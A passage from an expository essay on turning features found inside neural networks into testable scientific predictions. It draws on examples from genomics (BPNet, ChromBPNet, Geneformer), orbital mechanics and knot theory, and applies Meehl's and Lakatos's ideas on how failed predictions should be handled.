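A severe test needs a prediction specific enough to fail, but a feature readout consists of activations, which have no units outside the network. Multiplying a feature's activations by ten and dividing its decoder vector by ten leaves the autoencoder's reconstruction unchanged. A laboratory therefore can't check the claim that "the activation is 3 higher in patients" without using the same network and autoencoder. To make a claim that others can test, researchers have to convert the activation into a quantity that can be measured without the network.

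### From a feature to an interval

Suppose a network uses a blood sample to estimate whether someone has Alzheimer's, and one of its features is active mostly on short DNA fragments. The numbers in this example are invented. Researchers first replace the feature with a measurement that needs no network, such as the percentage of fragments shorter than 150 letters.

The researchers then check how closely this measurement follows the feature, using samples they didn't use to choose the cut-off. If each person's average activation has a correlation of 0.95 with the percentage of short fragments, the percentage accounts for about 90% of the variation in the activation. If the correlation is 0.5, it accounts for only 25%, and testing the percentage would be a poor test of what the feature responds to. In that case, they could look at the fragments where the measurement and the activation don't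 match, and revise the measurement.

The next step is to vary the input and see how the output changes. The researchers could replace some long fragments in real samples with short ones, or change the feature's activation directly. A classifier's output is usually in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the person has the disease. Suppose the log-odds rise by $\beta = 0.16$ for each additional percentage point of short fragments. If the percentage follows a bell curve with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in both groups, and the network's probabilities are accurate, the slope depends on the difference between the groups' averages:

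$$\beta = \frac{\mu_{\text{patients}} - \mu_{\text{controls}}}{\sigma^2}$$

With a standard deviation of 5 points, the variance is 25, so the implied difference is 0.16 × 25 = 4 points. This conversion can be wrong if the network also uses something correlated with fragment length, such as methylation, because the slope then reflects only part of the relation. Researchers who have the training data should compare the implied difference with the actual difference between patients and controls. In this simple case, they would not have needed the network once they had chosen what to measure. Simulation is more useful when the data contain few examples of the comparison they want to make.

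The 4-point prediction also needs an interval. Retraining the network on resampled sets of people, each time with new random starting weights, shows how much the prediction depends on who took part and on chance during training. Suppose the retrained networks' predictions have a standard deviation of 0.6 points. A new study with 200 people in each group adds a standard error of $5\sqrt{2/200} = 0.5$. The combined standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.78$, so the 95% interval for the new study's result is about 2.5 to 5.5 points. The interval doesn't cover errors that all the retrained networks share.

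Finally, the researchers write down what the rival explanations predict. If the difference came only from how laboratories handled the samples, it should disappear when one laboratory processes all of them together. If it came from poor general health, it might be 1.5 points, based on earlier studies of other illnesses. The new result would then fall between 2.5 and 5.5 only about 2% of the time, compared with about 95% if the researchers' prediction is right. A result inside that interval would favour their prediction over the general-health explanation by a factor of about 40, and any result outside it would count as a failure.

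### BPNet and the spacing of binding sites

In gene regulation, the useful comparisons are often rare in the data. Proteins called transcription factors control genes by binding to short DNA sequences, known as motifs. How strongly a protein binds can depend on which other motifs are nearby and how far away they are. The genome contains only some of the possible arrangements, and these differ in many ways besides spacing. Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021), in *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, trained a network called BPNet to predict binding from DNA so that they could vary the spacing in simulation.

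The researchers measured where four transcription factors (Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4) bind in mouse embryonic stem cells, using a method precise enough to show a protein's footprint on individual DNA letters. BPNet takes 1,000 letters as input and predicts the signal at each one. During training, they scored the shape of this predicted profile separately from total binding. They also gave BPNet a control measurement of the experiment's biases, so that it would not learn them as effects of the DNA sequence.

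On chromosomes excluded from its training, BPNet located binding peaks about as accurately as a repeat of the experiment did. It was much worse at predicting total binding, with a rank correlation of 0.62, compared with 0.94 between repeats. Avsec and colleagues had expected this, because the total may depend on how the cell packs its DNA and on more distant sequences. BPNet's predictions of where a protein binds are therefore more trustworthy than its predictions of how much of it binds.

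To find out which patterns BPNet relied on, the team used an attribution method to score each letter's contribution to the predicted profile. They grouped the high-scoring stretches into 51 recurring patterns, from which they chose 11 representative motifs. These motifs take the place of autoencoder features here. The simulation then asks how much a second motif changes the predicted binding at a first one. In its simplest form, the result is a ratio for each distance $d$:

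$$R(d) = \frac{\text{predicted binding at motif A, with motif B } d \text{ letters away}}{\text{predicted binding at motif A without motif B}}$$

Averaging over many background sequences reduces the influence of any one of them. A ratio of 1 means motif B makes no difference, and a ratio of 1.5 means it raises the predicted binding at A by half. Swapping the two motifs shows whether the effect works in both directions.

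The most striking result was that Nanog tended to bind motifs spaced about 10.5 letters apart, or a multiple of that. DNA's spiral makes a full turn about every 10.5 letters, so motifs at these distances are on the same side of it. The team also found that one transcription factor often helped another to bind but got little help in return.

The period of 10.5 letters is a quantitative claim, and it was surprising because earlier searches of whole genomes had rarely found any spacing rules. But most of the surprise is that a period exists at all. Biologists who accept that Nanog prefers one side of the DNA would expect a period close to 10.5 without using a network.

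Avsec and colleagues tested their predictions by using CRISPR, a tool for editing DNA, to change single letters in the genome of living cells. They describe the one-sided cooperation as validated. This is a directional prediction, but a fairly demanding one, because binding should fall when the researchers damage one motif of a pair and change much less when they damage the other. Destroying a motif doesn't test the period, since no pair remains whose spacing could matter.

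Testing the period would require changing the distance between motifs. If two Nanog motifs are 21 letters apart, inserting 5 letters should turn one of them to the other side of the DNA and weaken binding, while inserting 10 or 11 should restore most of it. If cooperation instead only faded with distance, binding would not recover. Showing that the period is 10.5 rather than 10 would be harder, because the two values predict clearly different results only at long distances. At 105 letters, for example, a period of 10.5 implies a peak and a period of 10 implies a trough, but the interaction may be too weak to measure at that distance.

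A method that uses no neural network gives some support for the period. The 2022 paper *MEPP* examined over 3 million stretches of mouse DNA around Nanog motifs, scored by a different binding experiment. Sox2 motifs near the bound Nanog motifs showed a period of about 10 letters. This is a different pair of motifs in the same type of cell, so the finding isn't an exact replication, but it makes the period much less likely to be an artefact of BPNet.

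Researchers can also check whether a simulation recovers spacings that biologists already know. *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development* (2026) used simulations to test 138 pairs of motifs and found that 67 had a significantly larger effect together than expected from each alone. For the protein p53, the best simulated spacing matched the known gap of 4 letters between its two binding sites. This match is a reason to take the method seriously for pairs whose spacing nobody has measured.

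### Recent tests in edited cells

Laboratories have continued to test predictions from such networks. *Cooperativity enables widespread role of low-affinity motifs in chromatin accessibility* (Weilert, Brennan and colleagues, August 2026) reports edits to mouse stem cells based on ChromBPNet, a relative of BPNet. ChromBPNet predicts accessibility, or how exposed a stretch of DNA is to proteins. The team was interested in weak motifs, which match a protein's preferred sequence so poorly that they are hard to tell from chance matches.

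One of these motifs, near the gene *Btbd11*, matched the preferred sequence at only 10 of 15 letters. ChromBPNet still predicted that it helps open the DNA, and that changing two letters would eliminate its contribution. The researchers made this change in living cells and found significantly lower accessibility around the motif, which confirms only the direction of the predicted effect. The network had also supplied a full predicted profile, so the experiment could have tested a number. The researchers acknowledge that the measured effect "differed slightly" from the prediction, but without a margin chosen beforehand, it is difficult to say whether a slight difference is a success.

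A second experiment tested which of two effects was larger. In the simulations, the same Sox2 motif had a larger effect when it was closer to a strong motif. The team separately edited two Sox2 motifs near another gene, *Akr1cl*, that were at different distances from a strong motif. They concluded that identical motifs have different effects depending on their neighbours. They used one-tailed tests, so these comparisons were also directional.

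The simulations gave more precise numbers than these experiments tested. For example, the predicted effect of strong Oct4-Sox2 motifs was about 35% larger in their natural surroundings than in random DNA, and that of weak motifs was roughly three times as large. Testing these averages would require edits at many sites in the genome. Two successful edits are good evidence that the network can identify weak motifs that matter, but researchers chose the sites, so we don't know how often a randomly chosen prediction would succeed.

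These cases don't involve sparse autoencoders, but the same procedure would work for a feature found by one. A biologist would translate the feature into a DNA sequence, simulate an edit, write down the predicted change with an interval, and then make the edit.

### Fitting a formula to part of a network

Physicists often want a formula instead of a single number. Symbolic regression searches for one by combining variables, constants and operations such as addition and division, and keeping the combinations that fit well without being too complicated. Suppose part of a network outputs 8, 2 and 0.5 at distances of 1, 2 and 4. The formula $8/r$ gives 8, 4 and 2, which fits badly, while $8/r^2$ fits exactly. A longer formula could fit equally well, but the search would reject it because the extra terms don't improve the fit.

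The number of possible formulas grows very quickly with their length, so searching for one that describes a whole dataset can be impractical. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019) proposed training a network first and then fitting formulas to its parts. It used a graph network, which treats objects as points and computes a message for each pair that can play the role of a force.

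Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, applied this idea to the solar system. They used positions and velocities of 31 bodies (the sun, the planets and the larger moons) at 30-minute intervals, with 30 years for training and three for validation. For each body $i$, the network predicted the acceleration as

$$\hat{a}_i = \frac{1}{v_i} \sum_{j \neq i} f_\theta(v_i, v_j, \vec{r}_{ij})$$

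Here $\vec{r}_{ij}$ is the distance and direction between two bodies, $f_\theta$ is a small neural network, and $v_i$ is a number that training adjusts for each body. The formula has the form of Newton's second law, acceleration equals force divided by mass, so $f_\theta$ has to act as a force and $v_i$ as a mass. The researchers also built in the third law by making the two bodies in each pair exert equal and opposite forces on each other. They did not specify how force depends on distance or what the masses were.

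After training, they fitted formulas to 500 outputs of $f_\theta$. Of more than a hundred million candidates, the one with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity was Newton's law of gravitation:

$$\vec{F} = -\frac{G M_1 M_2}{r^3}\,\vec{r}$$

The $r^3$ is correct because the vector $\vec{r}$ adds one factor of distance, so the strength of the force falls as $1/r^2$. The network's mass estimates were off by 9.1% on average. When the researchers replaced $f_\theta$ with the formula and estimated the masses again, the error fell to 1.6%. The formula also predicted orbits better than the network it came from, whose simulated orbits drifted from the true ones after several months.

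The errors in the masses were largest for bodies that hardly affect any others, as expected from Newton's theory. A body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, so its mass can be inferred only from its pull on other bodies. Lemos and colleagues repeated the training from ten random starting points. Networks that all lack the same information can agree on a wrong mass, and Lemos and colleagues warn that the spread of the ten results is not a true estimate of the error.

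The masses were a good test of the method because they could easily have come out wrong. They are weaker evidence about nature because the positions came from NASA's HORIZONS system, which calculates them from equations of motion that already include gravity and are fitted to observations. Lemos and colleagues present the result as a validation of their method on a known law. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), a review, an earlier version of the approach produced a new formula for predicting the concentration of dark matter from the mass nearby. That formula described a simulated universe, so astronomers would still have to test it on the real one.

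### A network that predicted orbits without the law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result. They trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the next position in a sequence of planet positions. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

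To find out whether the transformer had learned Newton's law, they trained it further on examples of the true force and looked at how it generalized. They reasoned that a network that already represented the relevant quantities should need only a few examples. With true forces for 1% of the positions in our own solar system, its predictions for the rest were poor. In a larger experiment with thousands of simulated systems, they fitted formulas to the predicted strength of the force in five different samples. They got five different formulas, all wrong. One was

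$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1))$$

where $m_1$ is one of the two masses. Three of the five formulas did not include the distance at all.

A badly designed search could also have produced nonsense, so Vafa and colleagues repeated it with a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities. The method predicted each force by averaging the forces in the two most similar examples. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from these predictions in all five samples. This control shows that the examples and the search were good enough to find the law.

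Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample. The five formulas don't quite establish this, because the predictions could instead follow one complicated function that no short formula describes. The search could then return a different bad approximation each time. In either case, the transformer's predicted forces don't follow Newton's law.

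The two studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Graph network (2022) | Transformer (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 31 bodies in our solar system | 10 million simulated solar systems |
| Input | Distance and direction between each pair | Positions, sorted into 7,000 bins per coordinate |
| Output | Acceleration | Next position |
| Built-in physics | Newton's second and third laws | None |
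| What the formula was fitted to | An internal part that acts as a force | Predicted forces after further training |
| Result | Newton's law of gravitation | Five wrong formulas |

The most important difference is probably the built-in physics. The graph network could predict accelerations only by adding up forces between pairs, so it contained a force to find, whereas the transformer could predict the next position in any way that worked. Vafa and colleagues make the same comparison and consider built-in knowledge a promising way to improve such models.

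*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found that less built-in knowledge may be enough. The paper first examined the transformer that Vafa and colleagues had released. The transformer treats each of the 7,000 bins as a separate symbol, so it starts training with no information about which bins are neighbours. Even after training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates only roughly, explaining about 86% of their variation ($R^2 \approx 0.86$). Without an accurate map of positions, a network can't accurately calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

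Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on exact coordinates, adding noise to the inputs so that small errors would not build up. They varied how many past positions each transformer could use, and probed it for the force and for the shape of the orbit.

| Past positions available | $R^2$ for the force | $R^2$ for the shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

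With 100 positions, the network seems to fit an ellipse to the path and continue it, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler might have done. With only two, it needs something like Newton's method. For a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

$$\vec{r}(t+\Delta t) \approx 2\vec{r}(t) - \vec{r}(t-\Delta t) + \vec{a}(t)\,\Delta t^2$$

The two past positions supply the first two terms, so the network has to work out the acceleration $\vec{a}$ from the planet's current position.

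This success depended on every simulated sun having the same mass. Vafa and colleagues varied the mass, so a network limited to two positions could not have predicted the orbits in their simulations accurately. Two positions give a planet's location and velocity but not the mass of its sun. The network would need at least one more position to estimate how strongly the sun pulls.

The networks with longer histories also made better predictions, although they represented the force less accurately. Someone who looked for a force in the network with the best predictions would therefore have chosen the wrong network. Kepler's ellipses are just as true of these orbits as Newton's law, but a physicist couldn't use them to predict what happens when a second star passes by. These experiments mostly support Posner and colleagues' view that the problem lies in training, since changing the design changed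 what a probe could find.

### When a simulated effect applies to the world

A simulated effect size describes the network, and the same number holds in a cell or a patient only if several further assumptions are true.

The most important assumption is that the quantity varied in the simulation is a cause of the outcome. This is often reasonable for DNA, because the sequence affects which proteins bind, but binding does not normally change the sequence. It is much less plausible for fragment length in Alzheimer's. If dying brain cells release short fragments, a simulation in which shorter fragments raise the predicted risk is varying an effect of the disease. The simulation could still help predict how patients and controls differ, but not what happens to a patient whose fragments a drug makes longer.

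The population also has to be similar enough to the one the model was trained on. BPNet was trained on data from mouse stem cells, and other types of cell contain different transcription factors in different amounts. A simulated effect of a Nanog motif might therefore be accurate for stem cells but meaningless for liver cells. The same problem arises in medicine when a model is used at another hospital that has older patients or diagnoses them differently.

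Researchers also have to get the units right. BPNet predicts counts of DNA fragments, which depend on how deeply a laboratory sequences its samples, so a ratio of two predictions is safer than a difference in counts. But that ratio doesn't measure the change in gene activity. If binding doubles, the gene may respond weakly, or not at all if it is already fully active.

Finally, the simulated inputs should resemble those the network was trained on. A motif surrounded by random letters is easy to analyse but unlike most natural DNA, so the network's output for it may be inaccurate. Weilert and colleagues therefore calculated effects in both random and real sequences. Changing activations directly is even riskier. In language models, Guo and colleagues found that nearly all of a typical change lay outside the directions in which activations varied among the prompts they compared. They compared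 at most eleven prompts at a time, which exaggerates the problem. Even so, researchers who change activations should check that the results resemble activations on real inputs.

### A precise wrong number

Violating the first assumption can produce a number that looks extremely reliable. Suppose older people have more short DNA fragments in their blood and worse memory, but the fragments have no effect on memory. In this invented example, the percentage of short fragments rises by 2 points per decade of age, and scores on a memory test fall by 3 points per decade. Age has a standard deviation of one decade. Unrelated factors add a variance of 2 to the percentage of short fragments and 7 to the memory score.

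A network learns to predict memory from the fragments of 10,000 people, without information about their age. The best prediction has a slope equal to the covariance of the two quantities divided by the variance of the fragment percentage:

$$\frac{2 \times (-3) \times 1^2}{2^2 \times 1^2 + 2} = \frac{-6}{6} = -1$$

When the researchers raise the percentage of short fragments by one point in a simulation, the predicted memory score falls by one point. With 10,000 people, the 95% interval for this change is −1.03 to −0.97. If they predict that a treatment lowering the percentage of short fragments by 4 points will raise the memory score by 3.9 to 4.1 points, the prediction will be risky but completely wrong.

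| Where the researchers look | Change in memory score per point of short fragments |
|---|---|
| Simulation with the network | −1.0 |
| New people from the same population | −1.0 |
| People whose ages vary half as much | −0.5 |
| People who are all the same age | 0 |
| Experiment that changes the fragments | 0 |

The second row is the dangerous one because its correlation, like any background correlation, will reappear in held-out data from the same population. More data will only narrow the interval around the wrong value, and retraining the network will not help because every copy learns the same relation.

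Giving the network each person's age would solve the problem here. The fragments would then add nothing to the prediction, so the simulated effect would be close to zero. This works only for confounders that someone has thought of and measured. BPNet accounts for confounding with a control measurement, and *ChromBPNet* (2025) similarly separates experimental biases from the effects of the DNA sequence.

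Avsec and colleagues also found a confounder of this kind in the genome itself. Some pairs of motifs recur at exactly the same distance, and most of these fixed distances come from retrotransposons, stretches of DNA that copy themselves into new places. Each copy carries both motifs and everything between them, so the distance stays the same whether or not the proteins that bind the motifs cooperate. It could easily be mistaken for evidence that the proteins must sit exactly that far apart to cooperate.

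## What a failed prediction refutes

When a prediction fails, at least one of the assumptions behind it must be false, but the failure doesn't show which one. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. It is especially awkward for claims based on features found inside a network, because researchers need several extra assumptions to derive a numerical prediction from a feature.

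### The premises behind a prediction

In *Appraising and Amending Theories*, Meehl wrote the logic of an empirical test as

$$(T \wedge A_t \wedge A_i \wedge C_p \wedge C_n) \rightarrow (O_1 \rightarrow O_2)$$

The symbol $\wedge$ means "and", and the arrows mean "if ... then". If everything in the first bracket is true, whenever researchers observe $O_1$ they should also observe $O_2$. The table applies the formula to an invented prediction that the share of short DNA fragments is 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points higher in Alzheimer's patients than in controls. $O_1$ is the comparison of the two groups' blood, and $O_2$ is a difference in that range.

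| Symbol | Premise | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| $T$ | The theory | Alzheimer's makes dying brain cells cut their DNA into shorter pieces |
| $A_t$ | Further theories about the same subject | Enough of this DNA reaches the blood |
| $A_i$ | Assumptions about the instruments | The sequencer detects short fragments as well as long ones |
| $C_p$ | All else is equal | Patients and controls don't differ in anything else that affects fragment length |
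| $C_n$ | The team followed the protocol | The laboratory froze every sample in time |

If the difference turns out to be 0.3 points, at least one of the five premises is false. Logic alone gives no more reason to blame $T$ than to blame the freezer.

The theory in the table doesn't imply any particular number. The researchers got the range of 2.5 to 5.5 points from a network, so their prediction depends on three more premises:

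$$(T \wedge L \wedge R \wedge M \wedge A_t \wedge A_i \wedge C_p \wedge C_n) \rightarrow (O_1 \rightarrow O_2)$$

$L$ is the premise that the label fits the feature. It would be false if the feature responded instead to a methylation pattern common on short fragments. $R$ is the premise that the network learned a regularity that also holds outside its training data. $M$ is the premise that the chosen measurement, the percentage of fragments below 150 letters, captures what "short" means in the label.

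How much a failure should count against the theory depends on how secure the other premises are. Let $p$ be the probability of the theory before the test, and $q$ the probability that all the other premises are true. Suppose these are independent, the prediction always succeeds if everything is true, and it is equally likely to fail whichever premise is false. Bayes' theorem then gives

$$P(T \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{p\,(1-q)}{1-pq}$$

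With the theory at 50% before the test and seven other premises, the result is:

| Probability of each other premise | Probability that all seven are true | Probability of the theory after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 93% | 6% |
| 95% | 70% | 23% |
| 90% | 48% | 34% |
| 80% | 21% | 44% |

In the bottom row, a whole study lowers the theory's probability only from 50% to 44%. Researchers can avoid this by checking the other premises first. $L$ and $M$ are easy to check because that requires only the network and some samples, not a new group of patients. $R$ is much harder to check, and it is often what the study was meant to find out.

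### A conjecture about knots

In pure mathematics, most of these premises aren't needed, so a failed prediction counts much more directly against the claim. *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that began with a network.

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space. Mathematicians describe knots with invariants, quantities that stay the same however someone moves the loop without cutting it. One invariant, the signature $\sigma$, is a whole number. Others describe the geometry of the space around the knot, which for most knots is hyperbolic, a type of curved geometry. Mathematicians had not known of any relation between the signature and this geometry.

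The team trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric invariants. On held-out knots, it was right 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and never off by more than 2. An attribution method, which averaged the size of the gradient for each input, picked out three numbers that describe the shape of the cusp, the region right next to the knot. These are the longitudinal translation $\lambda$ and the real and imaginary parts of the meridional translation $\mu$. The longitudinal translation corresponds to a trip along the string, and the meridional translation to a trip around it. A new network given only these three numbers did about as well as the original.

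The mathematicians on the team then combined the three numbers into one, which they named the natural slope:

$$\mathrm{slope}(K) = \mathrm{Re}(\lambda/\mu)$$

Here $\mathrm{Re}$ is the real part of a complex number. A linear model that used only the slope also reached 78%. The slope is roughly twice the signature, and the team conjectured a limit on how far apart the two could be. There should be constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ such that, for every hyperbolic knot $K$,

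$$|2\sigma(K) - \mathrm{slope}(K)| < c_1\,\mathrm{vol}(K) + c_2$$

where $\mathrm{vol}(K)$ is the volume of the space around the knot. Several large datasets supported this. The team's data included about 1.7 million knots with up to 16 crossings and about a million random ones with 80 crossings.

The conjecture is false. The team generated 35,870 knots from braids of four, five or six strands, specifically to disprove it, and used braids of a particular form to construct counterexamples. They then proved a different inequality. There is a constant $c$ such that, for every hyperbolic knot,

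$$|2\sigma(K) - \mathrm{slope}(K)| \le c\,\mathrm{vol}(K)\,\mathrm{inj}(K)^{-3}$$

The new quantity, $\mathrm{inj}(K)$, is the injectivity radius, which is small when the space around the knot contains a very short closed geodesic, a loop that is as straight as the geometry allows. Halving the radius makes the bound eight times as large. The proof is in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (2021), which Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2024) later published in *Geometry & Topology*.

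That paper also explains why volume alone can't bound the gap between $2\sigma$ and the slope. Adding more and more twists to certain knots makes the gap grow without limit, while the volume stays below a fixed value. But the twists also create shorter and shorter geodesics, so the injectivity radius shrinks and the corrected bound grows along with the gap.

The team could find the error because the conjecture was exact. It covered every hyperbolic knot, so they could test atypical ones, and it allowed the gap to grow only with the volume, which suggested looking for knots with a large gap and a small volume. A claim such as "the slope tends to rise with the signature" would have passed on the same millions of knots and would still be true, but it would have given nobody a reason to build strange braids.

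The conjecture could have been more exact still, because it did not specify $c_1$ and $c_2$. Any finite list of knots satisfies it if the constants are large enough, so refuting it took an infinite family of knots whose gap eventually exceeds the bound, whatever the constants. Davies and colleagues also suggest that the constant $c$ in the theorem might be at most 0.3, which a single knot could refute. Their data already show that $c$ must be at least 0.23392.

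The failure also left most of the network's contribution intact. The label fitted, since the slope alone predicted the signature as well as all the geometric invariants together. The regularity was also real, at least for knots like those in the datasets, and the error was in generalizing from those knots to all knots. Biology has the same risk, because researchers often test a claim on held-out samples from the same source as the training data and then state it about patients in general.

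### Regulators in single cells

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, got a much less clear-cut result from Geneformer and scGPT, two single-cell models each trained on the gene activity of roughly 30 million cells or more. Kendiukhov tested whether the models had learned which genes control which others, or only which genes tend to be active together.

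Kendiukhov trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer of both models, which gave 82,525 features for Geneformer's 18 layers and 24,527 for scGPT's 12. For each feature, he took the 20 genes with the highest average activation and checked whether they overlapped more than expected with any group of related genes in five databases. About 52% of Geneformer's features and 31% of scGPT's matched at least one group, such as genes for cell division or DNA repair.

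This test is fairly easy to pass, because a feature can match any of many groups. The databases also group genes that work together, and such genes are often active together, so a model that had learned only which genes are active together would also pass.

Another experiment tested whether Geneformer uses the features. Kendiukhov chose 50 features with many database matches, set each to zero, and compared the effect on predictions for that feature's matching genes with the effect on predictions for all other genes. The median ratio was 2.36, and 30 of the 50 features had a ratio above 2. In scGPT, the median was 0.98, and no feature reached 2.

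The most demanding test used laboratory-grown leukaemia cells (the K562 line) in which experimenters had turned down one gene with CRISPR interference. Kendiukhov selected 100 of the genes turned down this way, of which 48 were transcription factors with targets listed in TRRUST, a database of regulators and the genes they control. For each gene, he ran 20 cells through Geneformer and recorded which features in layer 11 changed compared with untreated cells. If Geneformer had learned what a regulator controls, turning down that regulator should change features whose top genes include its known targets.

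Turning down a gene changed at least one feature in 92 of the 100 cases, but the changed features matched the known targets for only 3 of the 48 regulators, or 6%. The study's minimum for success was 30%, or 15 regulators. If the true rate were 30%, 3 or fewer matches would occur in only about one in 17,000 studies, so bad luck in the choice of regulators does not plausibly explain the result.

Even the three successes may be accidental. If each regulator had a 5% chance of passing by luck, 2.4 of the 48 would pass.

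Kendiukhov considered whether the claim might still be true, since the autoencoder had been trained only on K562 cells, which were perhaps too uniform for it to find features for many regulators. He therefore trained new autoencoders on a mixture of K562 cells and immune, kidney and lung cells. At layer 11, the number of successes rose from 3 to 5, but none of the five regulators was among the original three, as one would expect if both sets were mostly luck. He concluded that the limitation lies in Geneformer itself.

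That conclusion goes further than the control allows. The control makes one rival explanation less likely, but several others remain.

| Premise | After the failure | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Many features match known groups of genes | Still stands | Compare with random sets of genes that are active together |
| Geneformer's predictions depend on the features | Still stands for most of the 50 | Remove features chosen at random |
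| Geneformer learned which regulator controls which genes | In doubt | Repeat the test once the premises below are secure |
| TRRUST lists the right targets for K562 cells | In doubt | Check whether the listed targets change in the original measurements |
| Twenty cells per gene are enough | In doubt | Use more cells |
| A regulator's targets would show up among a feature's top 20 genes | In doubt | Artificially lower the activity of known targets and see which features change |

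The check on the original measurements matters most. Regulators have different effects in different cell types, and Kendiukhov acknowledges that TRRUST contains only a fraction of the true relationships. If turning down a regulator in K562 cells does not noticeably change its listed targets, no model could have passed. Kendiukhov reports no positive control of this kind. GATA1, a well-studied regulator of blood cell development, would be a good one to check first. It passed with the mixed autoencoder but not with the one trained on K562 cells.

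Kendiukhov's conclusion may well be correct anyway, because other evidence supports it, including his earlier study of attention patterns and the poor performance of such models against simple baselines. These studies used different methods, so they don't share all the weak premises in the table. The perturbation test adds to this evidence but would be weak alone. It also provides no evidence about regulation in scGPT, because he ran it only on Geneformer.

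His treatment of the two failures is also uneven. When removing features from scGPT had no specific effect, he blamed the setup, in which he had to enter 1.0 for every gene because he had not kept the cells' original activity values. This is plausible, and he could test it by repeating the experiment with real values. Until someone does, we don't know whether the setup or scGPT's features caused the failure.

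### When a repair is legitimate

Scientists often respond to a failed prediction by changing an auxiliary assumption, and they are often right to. In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory, proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where that planet should be. In 1846 an observer found Neptune within about one degree of the calculated position. From 1859, astronomers tried the same repair for Mercury and searched for a planet called Vulcan, which nobody found. This time Newton's theory was wrong. Both repairs were still reasonable, because astronomers could use them to work out where to look for a new planet.

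The philosopher Imre Lakatos tried to describe how such repairs differ from excuses. He distinguished the hard core of a theory from its protective belt. In Meehl's version, the belt contains the less central parts of the theory, all the auxiliary premises, and even the reported observations. Scientists defend the core by letting failures change only the belt. A research programme is progressive if its repairs lead to new predictions, at least some of these succeed, and the repairs draw on ideas already in the theory. It is degenerating if it needs more and more repairs that do none of this.

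In *Appraising and Amending Theories*, Meehl argued that a theory is worth defending only if it has "money in the bank", meaning a record of risky predictions that succeeded or came close. Newton's theory had a very strong record by 1846. A theory that has only predicted the direction of effects has earned very little, since background correlations would have confirmed many of those predictions anyway.

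He also warned against "gerrymandering the ad hockery". Suppose a theory works in some groups of people but not in others, and its supporters add a new factor to explain the exceptions. They then have to explain why that factor doesn't also spoil the theory's success in the groups where it worked.

Meehl did not think anyone had given clear rules for choosing which premise to blame, and he offered his own advice only as rules of thumb. He also thought a false theory could be close enough to the truth to be worth amending. He compared such a theory to a newspaper report of a car accident that gets a driver's middle name wrong, which is strictly false but which nobody would throw away. The knot conjecture was also false but close enough to the truth to be worth amending.

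The repair of that conjecture meets every condition. The slope had an impressive record, since this one number had replaced all the geometric invariants without any loss of accuracy. The injectivity radius, which the repair added, was already one of the next most important inputs in the attribution results. The corrected inequality also has new consequences, such as a link between the signature and Dehn surgery, a way of building new spaces by cutting out a knot and gluing the space back differently. Declaring that the troublesome braids are not "natural" knots, a move Lakatos called monster-barring, would have been a bad repair.

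Researchers need real failures to repair a theory. Paul Meehl argues in a classic paper that rejecting a null hypothesis gives a psychologist no motivation to improve a theory in Lakatos's sense. It shows only that there is now enough data to estimate a bigger model.

### Relabelling a feature after a null result

Feature labels are unusually easy to repair because changing one takes no effort and, as the Alzheimer's example showed, a label is compatible with many claims. Suppose researchers tested the invented prediction of 2.5 to 5.5 points on 200 patients and 200 controls and found a difference of 0.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.7 to 1.3.

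They check the feature readout again and find that the feature is active only on short fragments without methyl groups. In samples from healthy people, its average activation correlates at 0.5 with the share of all short fragments, but at 0.95 with the share of short unmethylated ones. They change the label to "short unmethylated fragments" and repeat the simulation with the new measurement. It now implies that the share of these fragments, which make up about 3% of the total, is 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher in patients. They publish this range and recruit a new cohort.

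This is an acceptable repair. The evidence for the new label comes from the feature, not from the patients in the failed study. The new claim fits the old result, because a difference of 0.5 to 1 point lies inside the old confidence interval. It also explains why the old measurement missed the difference, since variation in the other short fragments would have hidden it. Most importantly, a new study could refute the claim. If the share of short unmethylated fragments has a standard deviation of 1 point, a study with 200 people in each group would have a standard error of only 0.1 points, small enough to test for the predicted difference.

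The researchers still get no credit for the new label until the new data arrive. They should also report the original failure and admit that they could have found the problem with $L$ and $M$ before they tested any patients.

Suppose instead that they search the failed study for subgroups and find that women over 75 with Alzheimer's do have more short fragments. They rename the feature "age-dependent fragmentation in women" and cite the same 400 people as support. This repair is unacceptable. Nothing in the readout suggested that the feature is related to age or sex, and the new label yields no prediction about data the researchers haven't seen. It is also gerrymandering, since they can't explain why the disease would not affect men's fragments. The subgroup could still be a real discovery, but to find out, they would have to test it in new patients as a new hypothesis, without citing the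 network as support.

Kendiukhov explains the failure by relabelling the features as responding to a cell's overall state rather than encoding regulation. This kind of relabelling is acceptable because it has testable consequences. If turning down either of two unrelated genes shifts a cell's activity in nearly the same way, the same features should change in both cases, even if the genes share no known targets.

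### Features without a track record

Most features that researchers propose as discoveries have never passed a risky test. Under a strict reading of Meehl's rule, researchers have no grounds to defend claims about these features and should drop each claim the first time it fails a test.

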